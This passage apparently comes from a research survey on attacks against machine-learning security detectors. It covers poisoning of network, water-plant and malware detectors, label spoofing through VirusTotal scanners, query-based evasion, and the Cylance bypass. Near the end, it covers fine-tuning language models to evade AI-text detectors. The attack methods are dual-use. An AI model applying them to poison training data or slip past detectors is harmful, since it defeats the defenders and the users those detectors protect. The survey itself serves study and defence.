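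In one example with 35% poisoning by the all-knowing attacker, ordinary PCA's main direction swung sharply towards the target route, while ANTIDOTE's moved less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that moderate poisoning brought the original detector close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE kept a much better balance between false positives and false negatives on nearly all routes. Without an attack, the two performed about equally well. ANTIDOTE relies on medians, which resist extreme values only while those values are in the minority, so an attacker who can alter most of the measurements can still move the median.

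### Detectors that model a physical process

In waterworks and chemical plants, physical laws connect the measurements. If the readings show a tank emptying while water flows in and nothing flows out, one of them must be wrong. An attacker who falsifies one sensor has to keep its readings consistent with all the others.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether this makes a detector harder to poison. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent sensor readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and controlled one sensor, which sent false readings to both the detector and the plant's controller. The detector retrained only on readings that had not triggered an alarm.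 The paper tested two ways of choosing the poisoned readings. One moved them step by step towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever an alarm went off. The other worked backwards through the training process to calculate which readings would shift the detector most.

Kravchik and Shabtai's data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore and included ten suitable attacks. At full strength, none could get past the detector, even after poisoning. When they made the attacks smaller, four succeeded, though one of these was too small to trigger an alarm even without poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other. The researchers concluded that such detectors were harder to manipulate than image classifiers.

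Their follow-up, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), suggests the opposite. It simulated seven of the ten water-plant attacks, shifting one sensor's reading by 83% to 100% of its normal range, and varied the sequence length (how many consecutive readings the detector examined at once) from 2 to 30. The step-by-step method succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and sequence length, using 1 to 39 poisoned sequences. Two of the seven attacks had failed in 2020 against a model of the same four signals.

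Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies constructed and measured the attacks. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai used the recorded attacks and measured how far a false reading went beyond the sensor's normal range. In 2022, the team applied similar changes to clean data, because the recordings did not contain the true readings, and measured how far the false reading was from the true one. A false reading of "nearly empty" can be far from a tank's true level and still within the normal range. In tests with artificial signals, both studies found it much easier to make the detector accept false values inside the normal range than values above its maximum. This suggests that these detectors resist readings they have never seen better than they resist familiar readings at the wrong time, which are enough to make a tank overflow.

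Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant that responded to the poison as it arrived. This was considerably harder because the plant's controllers reacted to each false reading and changed other measurements, which could set off the detector or shut the plant down too early. The team had to train one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. Using these models, they forced a shutdown in all four attacks, after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. In three attacks the detector gave no alarm at all. In the fourth, alarms fell from 349 to 71 and came only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

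Both studies assumed that the attacker knew a great deal, and the results depended on that knowledge. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in every test against a detector with a different type of neural network, although it reduced that detector's error on the attack. Changing only the training method stopped the poison less often. Of 32 successful poisonings, 13 still worked with one alternative method and 9 with another.

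Lower alarm thresholds and longer sequences also made poisoning harder, and longer sequences reduced the detector's accuracy score by only 2% to 4%. Running two detectors together, one with short sequences and one with longer ones, helped more. On artificial data, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to defeat one detector for a given attack and 5 to defeat the other, but 62 to defeat both at once.

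## How can a malware detector be poisoned through the files and labels it collects?

Malware detectors learn from labelled files, and their owners need more files than they can collect alone. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at tens to hundreds of millions. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones and the output of many build tools. Security companies therefore often take files, along with the verdicts of a pool of antivirus scanners, from services to which anyone can submit. Attackers can use these services to plant a backdoor with harmless files that the scanners label correctly, or they can trick the scanners into mislabelling files.

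### A backdoor made of harmless files

Suppose an attacker takes a few hundred harmless programs and gives them all the same odd combination of properties, such as an unusual version number and an unusual number of internal sections. The programs still work and do no harm, so the scanners correctly label them harmless, and they enter the training set with that label. Nearly every training file with the combination is now harmless, so the detector learns to treat it as evidence of harmlessness. The attacker later adds the combination, called the trigger, to a piece of malware, and the detector classifies the malware as harmless. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because nobody has to falsify a label.

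The effect is easiest to see in a detector that adds up weighted evidence and flags any file with a total above 0. Suppose the ordinary features of a piece of malware add up to +4. If training has given the trigger a weight of −6, the same malware with the trigger added scores −2 and passes. Malware without the trigger still scores +4, so the detector does as well as before on ordinary test files and its owner sees nothing wrong.

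Severi and colleagues chose their triggers using SHAP because it works on many types of detector. SHAP divides a detector's score among its features to show how much each one contributed. The most effective triggers combined the most influential features with values that were rare, or that the detector did not associate strongly with either class. Triggers made of values that already occurred together in real harmless files were less effective but blended in better.

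### Where the 97% figure comes from

The best-known result comes from EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. EMBER has 600,000 labelled Windows files for training, half of them malware. Severi and colleagues added an eight-feature trigger to 6,000 of the harmless files, or 1% of the training set. They then added the same trigger to malware that an unpoisoned detector had caught every time. The poisoned detector, which combined many small decision trees, caught less than 3% of this malware on average. Its accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1%. When they poisoned only 0.25% of the training set, the detector still missed more than half of the malware with the trigger.

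That attacker could set any of the 2,351 features to any value found in harmless training files. Someone editing a real program can't, because many of the features come from hash functions, which makes them very hard to control, and others change together. Severi and colleagues found only 17 that they could reliably set in arbitrary Windows programs. When they used only those and still poisoned 1% of the data, the same type of detector caught between 45% and 89% of the marked malware, depending on the strategy and how much the attacker knew. Poisoning 2% made the attack nearly as effective as the original.

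Editing can also break a program. In a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files, only 61% to 66% of the successfully marked malware still behaved maliciously. All the marked harmless programs were still judged harmless, which matters more to a poisoner, and two commercial scanners didn't change their verdict on any of them.

The attack also worked on other file types. A detector for malicious PDF files caught 21% of marked malware after 1.5% poisoning, and one for Android apps caught 43% after 2%. The 97% figure is best read as what an attacker with free control of the features can do. In these experiments, an attacker who had to edit real files typically got about half or less of the marked malware through at the same poisoning rate.

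### Why sparse regions make poisoning cheap

Later attacks needed far fewer files. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) traces the weakness to how the values of malware features are distributed. A feature that counts something in a file may range up to tens of thousands, but nearly all files have one of a few low values, so the rest of the range is almost empty.

Empty regions help the attacker because a few added files can greatly change the share of harmless files there. If 100,000 training files share a certain feature value and half of them are malware, adding 30 harmless files with that value raises the harmless share only from 50% to 50.01%, which is too little to change the detector. If only two files have the value, one harmless and one malicious, the same 30 files raise the harmless share from 50% to 97%. The detector can then treat the value as a sign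 that a file is harmless while misclassifying only one training file. A word that SpamBayes has never seen is easy to poison for the same reason.

To find such regions, Tian and colleagues calculated a variation ratio for each feature:

VR = 1 − *f*ₘ/*N*

Here *N* is the number of files and *f*ₘ is the number with the most common value. Continuous features were first divided into a few ranges. A low ratio means that most files share the same value or range. The trigger then uses a rare value from the part of the feature's range with the fewest files.

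As well as an empty region, the attack needs a trigger that helps the detector fit its training labels. If the attacker adds the trigger to a harmless program that already looks harmless, the detector can classify the program correctly from its other features and learns little about the trigger. If the program looks more like malware, those other features suggest the wrong label, and relying on the trigger is the easiest way to fit the right one. Tian and colleagues therefore measured how much each harmless file differed from the other harmless files and poisoned the ones that differed most.

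On EMBER, researchers added a four-feature trigger to 30 files, or 0.01% of the harmless ones. The poisoned neural network caught 0.2% of malware carrying the same trigger. In one test, a single poisoned file reduced this to zero. The attack's success depended heavily on which files the attacker chose. With 30 files and one of Severi and colleagues' 16-feature triggers, the network caught 42% of malware with the trigger when the attacker chose harmless files for their closeness to particular malware, and 3% when the attacker chose the worst-fitting ones. Adding many badly chosen files weakened the backdoor, because the detector could classify those files without the trigger.

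The attacker had fewer options with Android apps because the Drebin feature set records only whether each property is present, so no feature has a long range of unused values. With ten poisoned apps and a four-feature trigger, the detector caught 53% of malware containing the trigger, but a 32-feature trigger reduced this to 0.5%.

These attackers had full control of the features and the training data. Tian and colleagues also tried the attack with only 16 features that they could set in real Windows files, and with harmless files from outside the victim's training set. Thirty poisoned files still let nearly all the marked malware past a neural network. The attack was much less successful when they designed the poison on a neural network and used it against a detector made of decision trees, even with thousands of poisoned files. Trees learn if-then rules, which divide the feature space differently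 from a neural network. An attacker who doesn't know the type of detector therefore can't count on 30 files being enough.

The team also tested the explanation by removing the sparse regions, cutting off extreme feature values and merging thinly populated ranges with their neighbours. The detector's accuracy on clean files stayed at 99.2%, and a small number of poisoned files no longer produced a backdoor. An attacker could still build one with thousands of poisoned files.

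### Strong triggers are easier to find

A rare value makes a strong trigger, but it also makes the poisoned files stand out. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, keeping the trigger features fixed. They poisoned 1% of the data for a tree-based detector and then ran Isolation Forest, a filter that looks for unusual files. The table shows some of their results on the 2018 version of EMBER. Success means the poisoned detector passed marked malware that a clean detector had caught.

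| How the attacker chose the trigger's values | Success with random harmless files | Success with malware-like harmless files | Poison the filter found (malware-like files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Values high in the usual range | 46% | 94% | 6% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 47% | 87% | 0% |

Choosing trigger values that blend in weakens the attack a lot if the attacker marks random files, but only a little if the attacker marks files that resemble malware. When the marked files resemble malware, the filter also finds almost none of them.

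The contrast was sharper on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, where the rare-value trigger succeeded 16% of the time with random harmless files and 99% with malware-like ones. The older attack had become much less effective on newer data, and a better choice of files made it effective again. However, Utomo and colleagues changed only the numbers that describe the files and did not build working programs with these triggers.

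All of these attackers had to know which features the detector used, which Severi and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for detectors that read a file's raw bytes and are updated with newly collected files. Its attacker makes harmless programs that resemble malware instead of searching for them, by repeatedly altering a harmless program, without changing what it does, until the current detector gives it a more suspicious score. The attacker then adds the trigger. These alterations strengthened the backdoor most when only a small share of the training files was poisoned. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works, but does need to see its numerical scores, which not every product reveals.

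A backdoor can also be made to work only for chosen families of malware, as in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022). A defender who tests the trigger on other malware is then less likely to notice the backdoor.

### How scanners' verdicts become labels

A clean-label attacker has to accept whatever label the scanners give. Label spoofing removes that limit by altering a file so that the scanners mislabel it. It works because many training sets take their labels from VirusTotal. The service lists each scanner's result rather than giving a single verdict, as *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, points out. Whoever builds the training set decides how many detections make a file malicious.

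There is no agreed number of detections for labeling a file malicious. For the original EMBER, a file counted as malicious at about 40 detections and as harmless if it had none. Tian and colleagues used a threshold of ten for their Android apps, while Joyce and colleagues required detections by five unrelated scanners for EMBER2024. A higher threshold makes the malicious label more reliable but misses more real malware.

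Counting scanners protects against independent mistakes, but not against a mistake that many of them share. *AndroTruth* (2025) points out that if several scanners misidentify a file in the same way, tools that merge the scanners' names for malware families may pass on the error instead of correcting it. An attacker who can cause the same mistake in many scanners can therefore choose the label.

Attackers can manipulate the labels a detector learns from because scanners and learning-based detectors analyze files differently. Scanners still rely heavily on signatures, which are small fixed patterns such as a distinctive string, a fragment of code or the fingerprint of a known malicious file. One match is enough to flag a file, whatever else it contains. A learning-based detector combines evidence from the whole file, so changing a few bytes barely affects the features it uses. An attacker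 can therefore add or remove a signature to produce two files with almost the same features but opposite labels.

### AndroVenom: making harmless apps look malicious

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025; journal version March 2026) introduced label spoofing with a method called AndroVenom. The attacker puts a small, well-known malicious file inside a harmless Android app, where it never runs. The scanners recognise the file and flag the whole app. The file is in a part of the app that the common feature extractors, the programs that turn apps into lists of numbers, don't read. The numbers the learning-based detector receives therefore stay the same, but the app now has a malicious label, so the detector learns that apps like it are malware.

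The team tested the first half of this attack on the live VirusTotal service by submitting 160 altered apps. On average, 13 of 62 scanners flagged each one. To check that repackaging hadn't caused the alarms, they also submitted 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without the malicious file, and no scanner flagged any of them. A tool that merges the scanners' family names assigned each altered app to the family of the malicious file inside it, so an attacker could also choose the family label. The team labelled the 160 apps as research samples and had them deleted afterwards.

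The researchers simulated the second half of the attack, the poisoning, because they didn't want to contaminate public data. They used about 40,000 apps, roughly half of them malware, and relabelled some of the harmless training apps as malicious. The table shows how much malware the detectors then caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless apps. The first three detectors use Drebin features, such as permissions and the system functions an app calls. MaMaDroid describes sequences of such calls, and MalScan describes which functions call one another.

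| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

Lan and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that 1% poisoning is enough for a denial of service. Serious damage usually took 5% to 10% poisoning or more, and the boosted trees held up well throughout. At 1%, no detector lost more than two percentage points. The damage at 1% was larger with a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.1% of harmless apps, where the neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%. But that network's results varied by about 13 points between runs even without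 poison, and the other detectors lost less than four points.

The targeted attack is more worrying. The attacker picks one harmless app, makes slightly different copies of it and gets the scanners to label them all as malware. The copies surround the original in feature space, so the detector comes to treat the original as malware too. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok. When five copies made up 0.015% of the training data, the detectors flagged the genuine app in 80% to 100% of runs at the 1% false positive threshold. Their detection of actual malware hardly changed.

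The results again depended on the threshold. When the owner allowed only 0.1% false positives, five copies never worked against the support vector machine or the boosted trees that used Drebin features. Even 1,000 copies did not fool the support vector machine. The detectors based on MaMaDroid and MalScan flagged the app in 90% and 80% of runs. The researchers tested only one target app and made the copies by changing feature values, not by building apps.

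In Barreno and colleagues' scheme, both versions are availability attacks because they cause false positives, although Lan and colleagues call the targeted version an integrity attack. The targeted version harms the developer whose app the detector blocks and the users who can't install it, but it doesn't help malware get through.

One natural defence is to remove any training file whose label differs from those of its nearest neighbours. It fails against the targeted attack because the nearest neighbours of a poisoned copy are mostly other poisoned copies. At the strict threshold, the defence stopped 100 poisoned copies from fooling the MalScan detector, but the detector's catch rate fell from 63% to 15%. At the looser threshold, the defence usually failed to protect the app.

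### Bi-Iocane: changing labels in both directions

AndroVenom needs a part of the file that the detector ignores, and it can only make harmless software look malicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bi-Iocane, an attack on Windows detectors meant to remove both limits. The attacker submits altered copies of malware to a scanner and uses the verdicts to find the small parts of the file that the scanner reacts to. Altering those parts can make the scanner label the malware harmless, and copying them into a harmless program can make it label that program malicious. The attacker then produces many wrongly labeled near-copies of a file, and a detector trained on them misjudges the unaltered original.

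Hiding malware from a single scanner succeeded 91% of the time and required changing about nine bytes per million on average. Making harmless programs look malicious was less reliable. Yang and colleagues found fragments that could do this for ten of the 13 scanners they tested, with an average success rate of 86% among those ten.

They then used all 13 scanners together to label training data. Their collection contained 241,070 Windows files, and they trained eight detectors that used very different features, including raw bytes, program structure and pictures generated from the files. The attacker had 60 targets, half malware and half harmless programs. With 100 poisoned files per target, the detectors misjudged an average of 92.08% of the targets (96.66% of the malware and 87.50% of the harmless programs). Accuracy on other files barely changed.

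Yang and colleagues correctly give the poisoning rate as 0.06% per target, but the attacker poisoned the data for all 60 targets at once, so poison made up 3.7% of the training set. At the lowest dose, with five poisoned files per target and 0.22% poison overall, the success rate was 56%. A separate experiment is better evidence for the 0.06% figure, because the team attacked one target at a time and the training set contained no other poison. All eight detectors misjudged both targets, a well-known piece of ransomware and the main program of an antivirus product, though two files are a small sample.

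Yang and colleagues tested six standard defences, which did little to stop the attack. Most of them remove training files that look unusual or that are suspiciously hard or easy for the detector to fit. The strongest on average reduced the attack's success rate from 92.08% to 82.14%. These defences look for files that differ from the rest, but the poisoned files closely resemble ordinary ones. The filters also have no independent way to check whether a file's label is wrong.

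The rule for combining the 13 scanners' verdicts also affected how hard the attack was. A file was labelled malicious if any scanner flagged it, and harmless otherwise. This rule helps an attacker who wants harmless programs labelled malicious, but hinders one who wants malware labelled harmless. It would be harder to fill a real training set with harmless programs labelled malicious if that label required five or ten detections.

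Yang and colleagues therefore also tested 30 altered files of each kind on VirusTotal. Average detections of the harmless programs rose from zero to 25.9, well above the thresholds of five and ten. Average detections of the malware fell from 52.4 to 29.4, but a builder using those thresholds would still label it malicious. The original EMBER rule leaves files with between zero and 40 detections unlabeled, so a builder following it would not label the average altered file of either kind. The researchers estimate that their method could extend to the other scanners without changing the files much, but they have not shown this.

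### What each attacker must know

The four approaches need different knowledge and cause different errors.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Error | Must the attacker alter the file that the detector later misjudges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in chosen features | The detector's features, and similar data to design the trigger | False negatives | Yes, by adding the trigger |
| RAMP | Scores from the detector before its update | False negatives | Yes, by adding the trigger |
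| AndroVenom | A file that many scanners recognise, and a place that feature extractors ignore | False positives | No |
| Bi-Iocane | Verdicts from the scanners that supply the labels | Either | No |

A backdoor takes more knowledge of the detector than label spoofing does, but the attacker can reuse its trigger to hide malware that didn't exist when the detector was trained. With label spoofing, one set of poisoned files can affect several kinds of detector, but the targeted versions work only for files the attacker chose in advance. A criminal who wants to use AndroVenom or Bi-Iocane against a rival's product already knows the target, while one who wants to protect future malware has to make sure it closely resembles the version used for the poisoning.

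AndroVenom relies on the detector ignoring part of the app, so a defender can also respond by extracting features from that part. Bi-Iocane doesn't rely on this, so adding features is a less promising defense against it.

### From a false label to a real training set

The live tests show only that an outsider can make enough of VirusTotal's scanners flag harmless software to cross common thresholds for labeling a file malicious. In every study, the researchers then added the poisoned data to a training set themselves, and none followed a submitted file into a company's detector. Yang and colleagues state that their results assume the victim will collect the attacker's files.

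The assumption is plausible. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019), an earlier conference talk on the work of Severi and colleagues, describes antivirus vendors as often relying on VirusTotal and similar feeds for training data. Two of the four researchers worked for the security company FireEye at the time. Lan and colleagues more cautiously assume only that people who build learning-based detectors use the labels that result from VirusTotal submissions, not that antivirus companies retrain their main scanners on those submissions.

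Whether a poisoned file gets into the training data also depends on its label. Android researchers usually take malware from VirusTotal but harmless apps from the Google Play store, which checks them first. A harmless app falsely labeled malicious would come in through VirusTotal with the real malware. A backdoored harmless app, or malware falsely labeled harmless, would have to get past the store's checks or reach a builder who takes harmless files from an open feed. Tian and colleagues argue that builders need too much software to use only what they can trace. This argument is more convincing for Windows, where no single store supplies most programs.

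Builders also rarely use everything they collect. Lan and colleagues' own collection included only 100 to 114 apps from each malware family, so five poisoned copies among many more submissions might never be selected. An attacker can submit more, but a hundred near-copies of one program are easier to spot. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, limiting the number of similar files and checking files whose labels change suddenly, but they did not test their attack against these measures. Waiting before labelling files, as EMBER2024 does for 30 days, might catch disguised malware because scanners update their signatures in the meantime. Waiting would help less with a harmless app that contains a genuine malware signature, because the scanners have no obvious reason to stop flagging it.

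Some methods of selecting files for retraining could help the attacker. Owners who retrain in response to concept drift look for new files that differ from the old ones, and poisoned files may differ in the same way. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) warn in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that a drift monitor may therefore select poisoned files. They tested a way to tell poisoned files from files that have only drifted, which adds noise to a file's features and measures how much the detector's score changes. Scores should change more for files with a trigger, because the noise damages the trigger. Their preliminary results on network traffic and Android malware were encouraging, but they tested only detectors that already had a backdoor, and before the first poisoned retraining a detector has no backdoor for the noise to disturb.

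## What can attackers learn by probing a detector in use?

People who send items to a detector can often see what it did with them. A spammer can open a webmail account, send test messages to it and check which ones reach the inbox. A bounced email shows that the receiving server refused the message, and sometimes includes the reason. An unusual delay may mean that the server held the message for further checks. Some products also report a score, which helps an attacker more than a verdict because it shows whether a change made the item look less suspicious, even if the detector still flags it.

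The attackers behind Bi-Iocane used scanners' verdicts to flip training labels. Attackers usually probe a detector for a simpler reason, to find a disguise that gets past it.

### Finding the cheapest disguise

Disguising a message can cost the spammer sales. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many verdicts an attacker needs to find a disguise that is close to the cheapest possible. Their attacker knows the features, has one item that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can send any other item to see the verdict. The cost of an item *x* is its distance from the attacker's ideal item *t*, with each feature weighted by how much the attacker minds changing it:

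cost(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ · |*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|

Lowd and Meek studied linear detectors, which add up weighted features. Suppose a filter gives 6 points for each link and 2 for each exclamation mark, subtracts 3 for each everyday word, and flags messages above 30 points. The spammer knows the three features but not the points. The spammer's ideal message has four links, nine exclamation marks and no everyday words. It scores 42 points, so the filter flags it. The spammer then sends nine test messages.

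| Query | Links | Exclamation marks | Everyday words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | passes |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | passes |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | flagged |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | passes |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 | flagged |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | passes |
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 1 | flagged |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 | passes |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | passes |

The first three queries show that the filter accepts two links but not three. The next five show that removing three exclamation marks, or adding two everyday words, makes up for the third link. The ideal message has two links too many, so the spammer can remove two links, remove six exclamation marks or add four everyday words. If removing a link carries a penalty of 5 and every other change a penalty of 1, these options have total penalties of 10, 6 and 4. The last query confirms that the option with the lowest penalty works.

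Each extra feature adds one more search of this kind, and doubling the precision adds about one query to each search. Trying every combination would be far slower. With ten possible values per feature, three features give 1,000 combinations and 20 features give 10²⁰. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear detectors with continuous features, an attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest change that evades detection, and that the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features.

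Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, which makes the spammer's problem harder because repeating a word has no further effect. Even determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known. The spammer can still find a good disguise without knowing which words matter. Starting from a legitimate message that passes the filter, the spammer turns it into the spam one word at a time, keeping each step that still passes. The spammer also tries replacing two of the remaining differences from the spam with one. When neither move works any more, the message has at most twice as many differences from the spam as the best disguise.

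Lowd and Meek simulated this attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words against one filter, and took 119,000 queries and changed 10 words against the other. With 1,000 randomly chosen words, the medians fell to 23,000 and 9,000 queries, with only a few more word changes. These figures exclude the 16% and 28% of runs in which the spammer never found a word that affected the verdict.

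A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical, and 261,000 test emails to one account would be easy to notice. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to detectors whose flagged or accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include the centre-and-radius detector and some PCA detectors. Mapping the whole boundary of such a region can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker needs only one cheap point on the other side of it. If the attacker knows that some disguise of cost *C*⁻ works and that none cheaper than *C*⁺ does, a binary search gets within a factor of 1 + ε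 of the lowest cost in

*L* = ⌈log₂( log₂(*C*⁻/*C*⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉ steps.

If the two costs differ by a factor of 100 and the attacker will accept a cost 10% higher than necessary, the search takes six steps, though each step can take several queries per feature. The proofs assume that the detector doesn't change during the search and always gives the same verdict on the same item.

### Five hundred tries against a 99% detector

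An attacker can also just keep trying. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) records a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike. If a detector catches 99% of malware, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A footnote adds that each attempt must be statistically independent of the others. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, repeats the figure without this important condition.

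| What happens | Chance that at least one attempt gets through |
|---|---|
| 500 independent attempts | 99.3% |
| 50 batches of ten variants that pass or fail together | 39.5% |
| The owner blocks the attacker after 20 independent attempts | 18.2% |
| The same file 500 times, with an unchanged detector | 1% |

Real attempts to evade a detector are often alike, because the quickest way to produce 500 malicious files is to make small changes to one. A detector that recognises what the variants share will catch them all.

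Dependence can also help the attacker, because someone who learns from each failure, as in the search above, should do better than someone who guesses at random. The 99% detection rate is usually measured on malware in a test set, so it may not hold for files designed to evade the detector. Krasser's sum is therefore a poor estimate of any particular attacker's chances, but it shows why a high detection rate is not enough when attempts cost almost nothing. He concluded that defenders should try to make attacks more expensive.

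### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. Its researchers had found that the product strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. Appending those strings to malware was often enough to make the product accept it, and the malware still worked.

Skylight tried this on 384 malicious files, and 84% of them then passed, according to Hoffman. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight as saying "close to 90%". SecurityWeek reports that many files' scores rose from about −900 (clearly malicious) to about 900 (harmless).

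BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed the description "universal bypass". It wrote that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and pointed to other layers of protection. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reported that the company's own tests found a 50% success rate, and judged that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

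BlackBerry's fix added tampering checks to the feature-extraction software, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers received it automatically from July 21, three days after the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still tamper with the remaining features.

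The case is weaker evidence about probing from outside than people sometimes think, because Skylight had analysed how the product extracted its features. Someone who can only send emails to a filter can't do that. But any product that runs on customers' computers gives attackers a chance to do similar analysis.

### Training a program to get past a detector

Attackers can use reinforcement learning to automate the search for changes that get malware past a detector. A program tries alterations that leave the malware working, receives a reward when the detector classifies the altered file as harmless, and gradually learns which alterations to choose.

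*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews several of these programs, most of which need only the detector's verdict. Gym-malware, an early one, got 10% to 24% of files past its target, about two percentage points more than random alterations did. The newer MalwareTotal got 98.67% past a detector trained on EMBER and more than 92% past each of two commercial products.

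Košťál and Jureček used five such programs to build their own collection. In one part of it, 98.35% of the altered files evaded an EMBER detector, but that rate overstates the attack's effect because the detector had caught only 42.1% of the original files. In the other part, the detector had caught 73.4% of the originals, and 92.20% of the altered files evaded it.

The same method works on detectors of AI-written text. These detectors don't separate harmful content from harmless, but researchers have measured attacks on them in unusual detail. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had a language model write two continuations of the same opening and used a detector to pick the one that looked more human. They then trained the model to prefer that continuation, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

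They measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Less than a day of training reduced the AUROC of one widely used detector from 0.84 to 0.63 with little change in the model's general language ability. With a weaker penalty, the AUROC fell to about 0.3, with some loss of quality. About 10,000 queries were enough for a useful effect, and that many queries typically cost less than $150 for the commercial detectors in the study.

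In a test on creative writing, the commercial detector Originality caught 89% of machine-written texts while flagging 1% of human ones. The share of machine-written texts it caught fell to 32% after one round of training against it and to 23% after a second.

Later attacks were more effective. *AuthorMist* (2025) trained rewriting models against several commercial detectors, and each model got at least 92% of its texts past the detector it was trained against. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reduced one strong detector's catch rate from 99% to below 20%, at a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a rewriter against two detectors and tested it on four. On average, the four caught only 2.4% of the rewritten texts at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts. The training reward weighted evasion ten times as heavily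 as preserving meaning, so the catch rate alone does not show how useful the rewritten texts would be.

### Why one disguise can fool several detectors

An attacker who can't probe the real target can practise on a substitute, such as a free detector or one trained on similar data, and send only the finished item to the target. This works when the disguise transfers, meaning it also fools detectors the attacker never tested. Detectors trained for the same task often rely on the same patterns, so removing a pattern from an item can fool several detectors at once. Hoffman notes that the attacker's success depends on how closely the substitute matches the target.

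Ranganath and Ramesh tested this by keeping two of their four detectors out of training. One caught 0.2% of the rewritten texts and the other caught 8.9%. The attack queried neither detector while rewriting the texts.

Attacks trained against one detector transfer unevenly to others. Nicks and colleagues found that training against one detector reduced Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, probably because the two use similar neural networks, but had no effect on two other commercial products. Training against detectors that were easy to beat also tended to transfer poorly. Training against the commercial detector Winston reduced Winston's AUROC to 0.20, but the median AUROC across five detectors rose slightly. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that its attack also worked on other detectors but was strongest against the one used in training.

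Programs that alter malware to evade detection have shown weaker transfer between detectors. Košťál and Jureček report that one such program got 54% of files past an EMBER detector but an average of 2.3% past commercial scanners, and that random alterations transferred at least as well. An attacker who practises only on a research detector may mostly learn quirks specific to that detector.

Some features of machine-written text are also hard to remove by training against a detector. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) repeated the Nicks attack on a detector that compares writing style. Its AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, even when they trained directly against it. The detector had the advantage of holding 100 examples of the original model's writing, but a detector that compared the meaning of the same examples did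 much worse. They then built a rewriter that imitated particular human authors, and it fooled every detector they tried when each had only one text to judge. Detection recovered as they supplied more texts from the same source. If the same holds for spam or phishing, someone who sends many messages would be easier to detect than someone who sends one.

### Scanning services for criminals

Malware authors who test files on VirusTotal risk exposing them, because security companies receive the files. Criminal scanning services offer similar scans but promise not to share the files. Customers can keep altering a file until nothing flags it, and antivirus companies may not see it until the attack.

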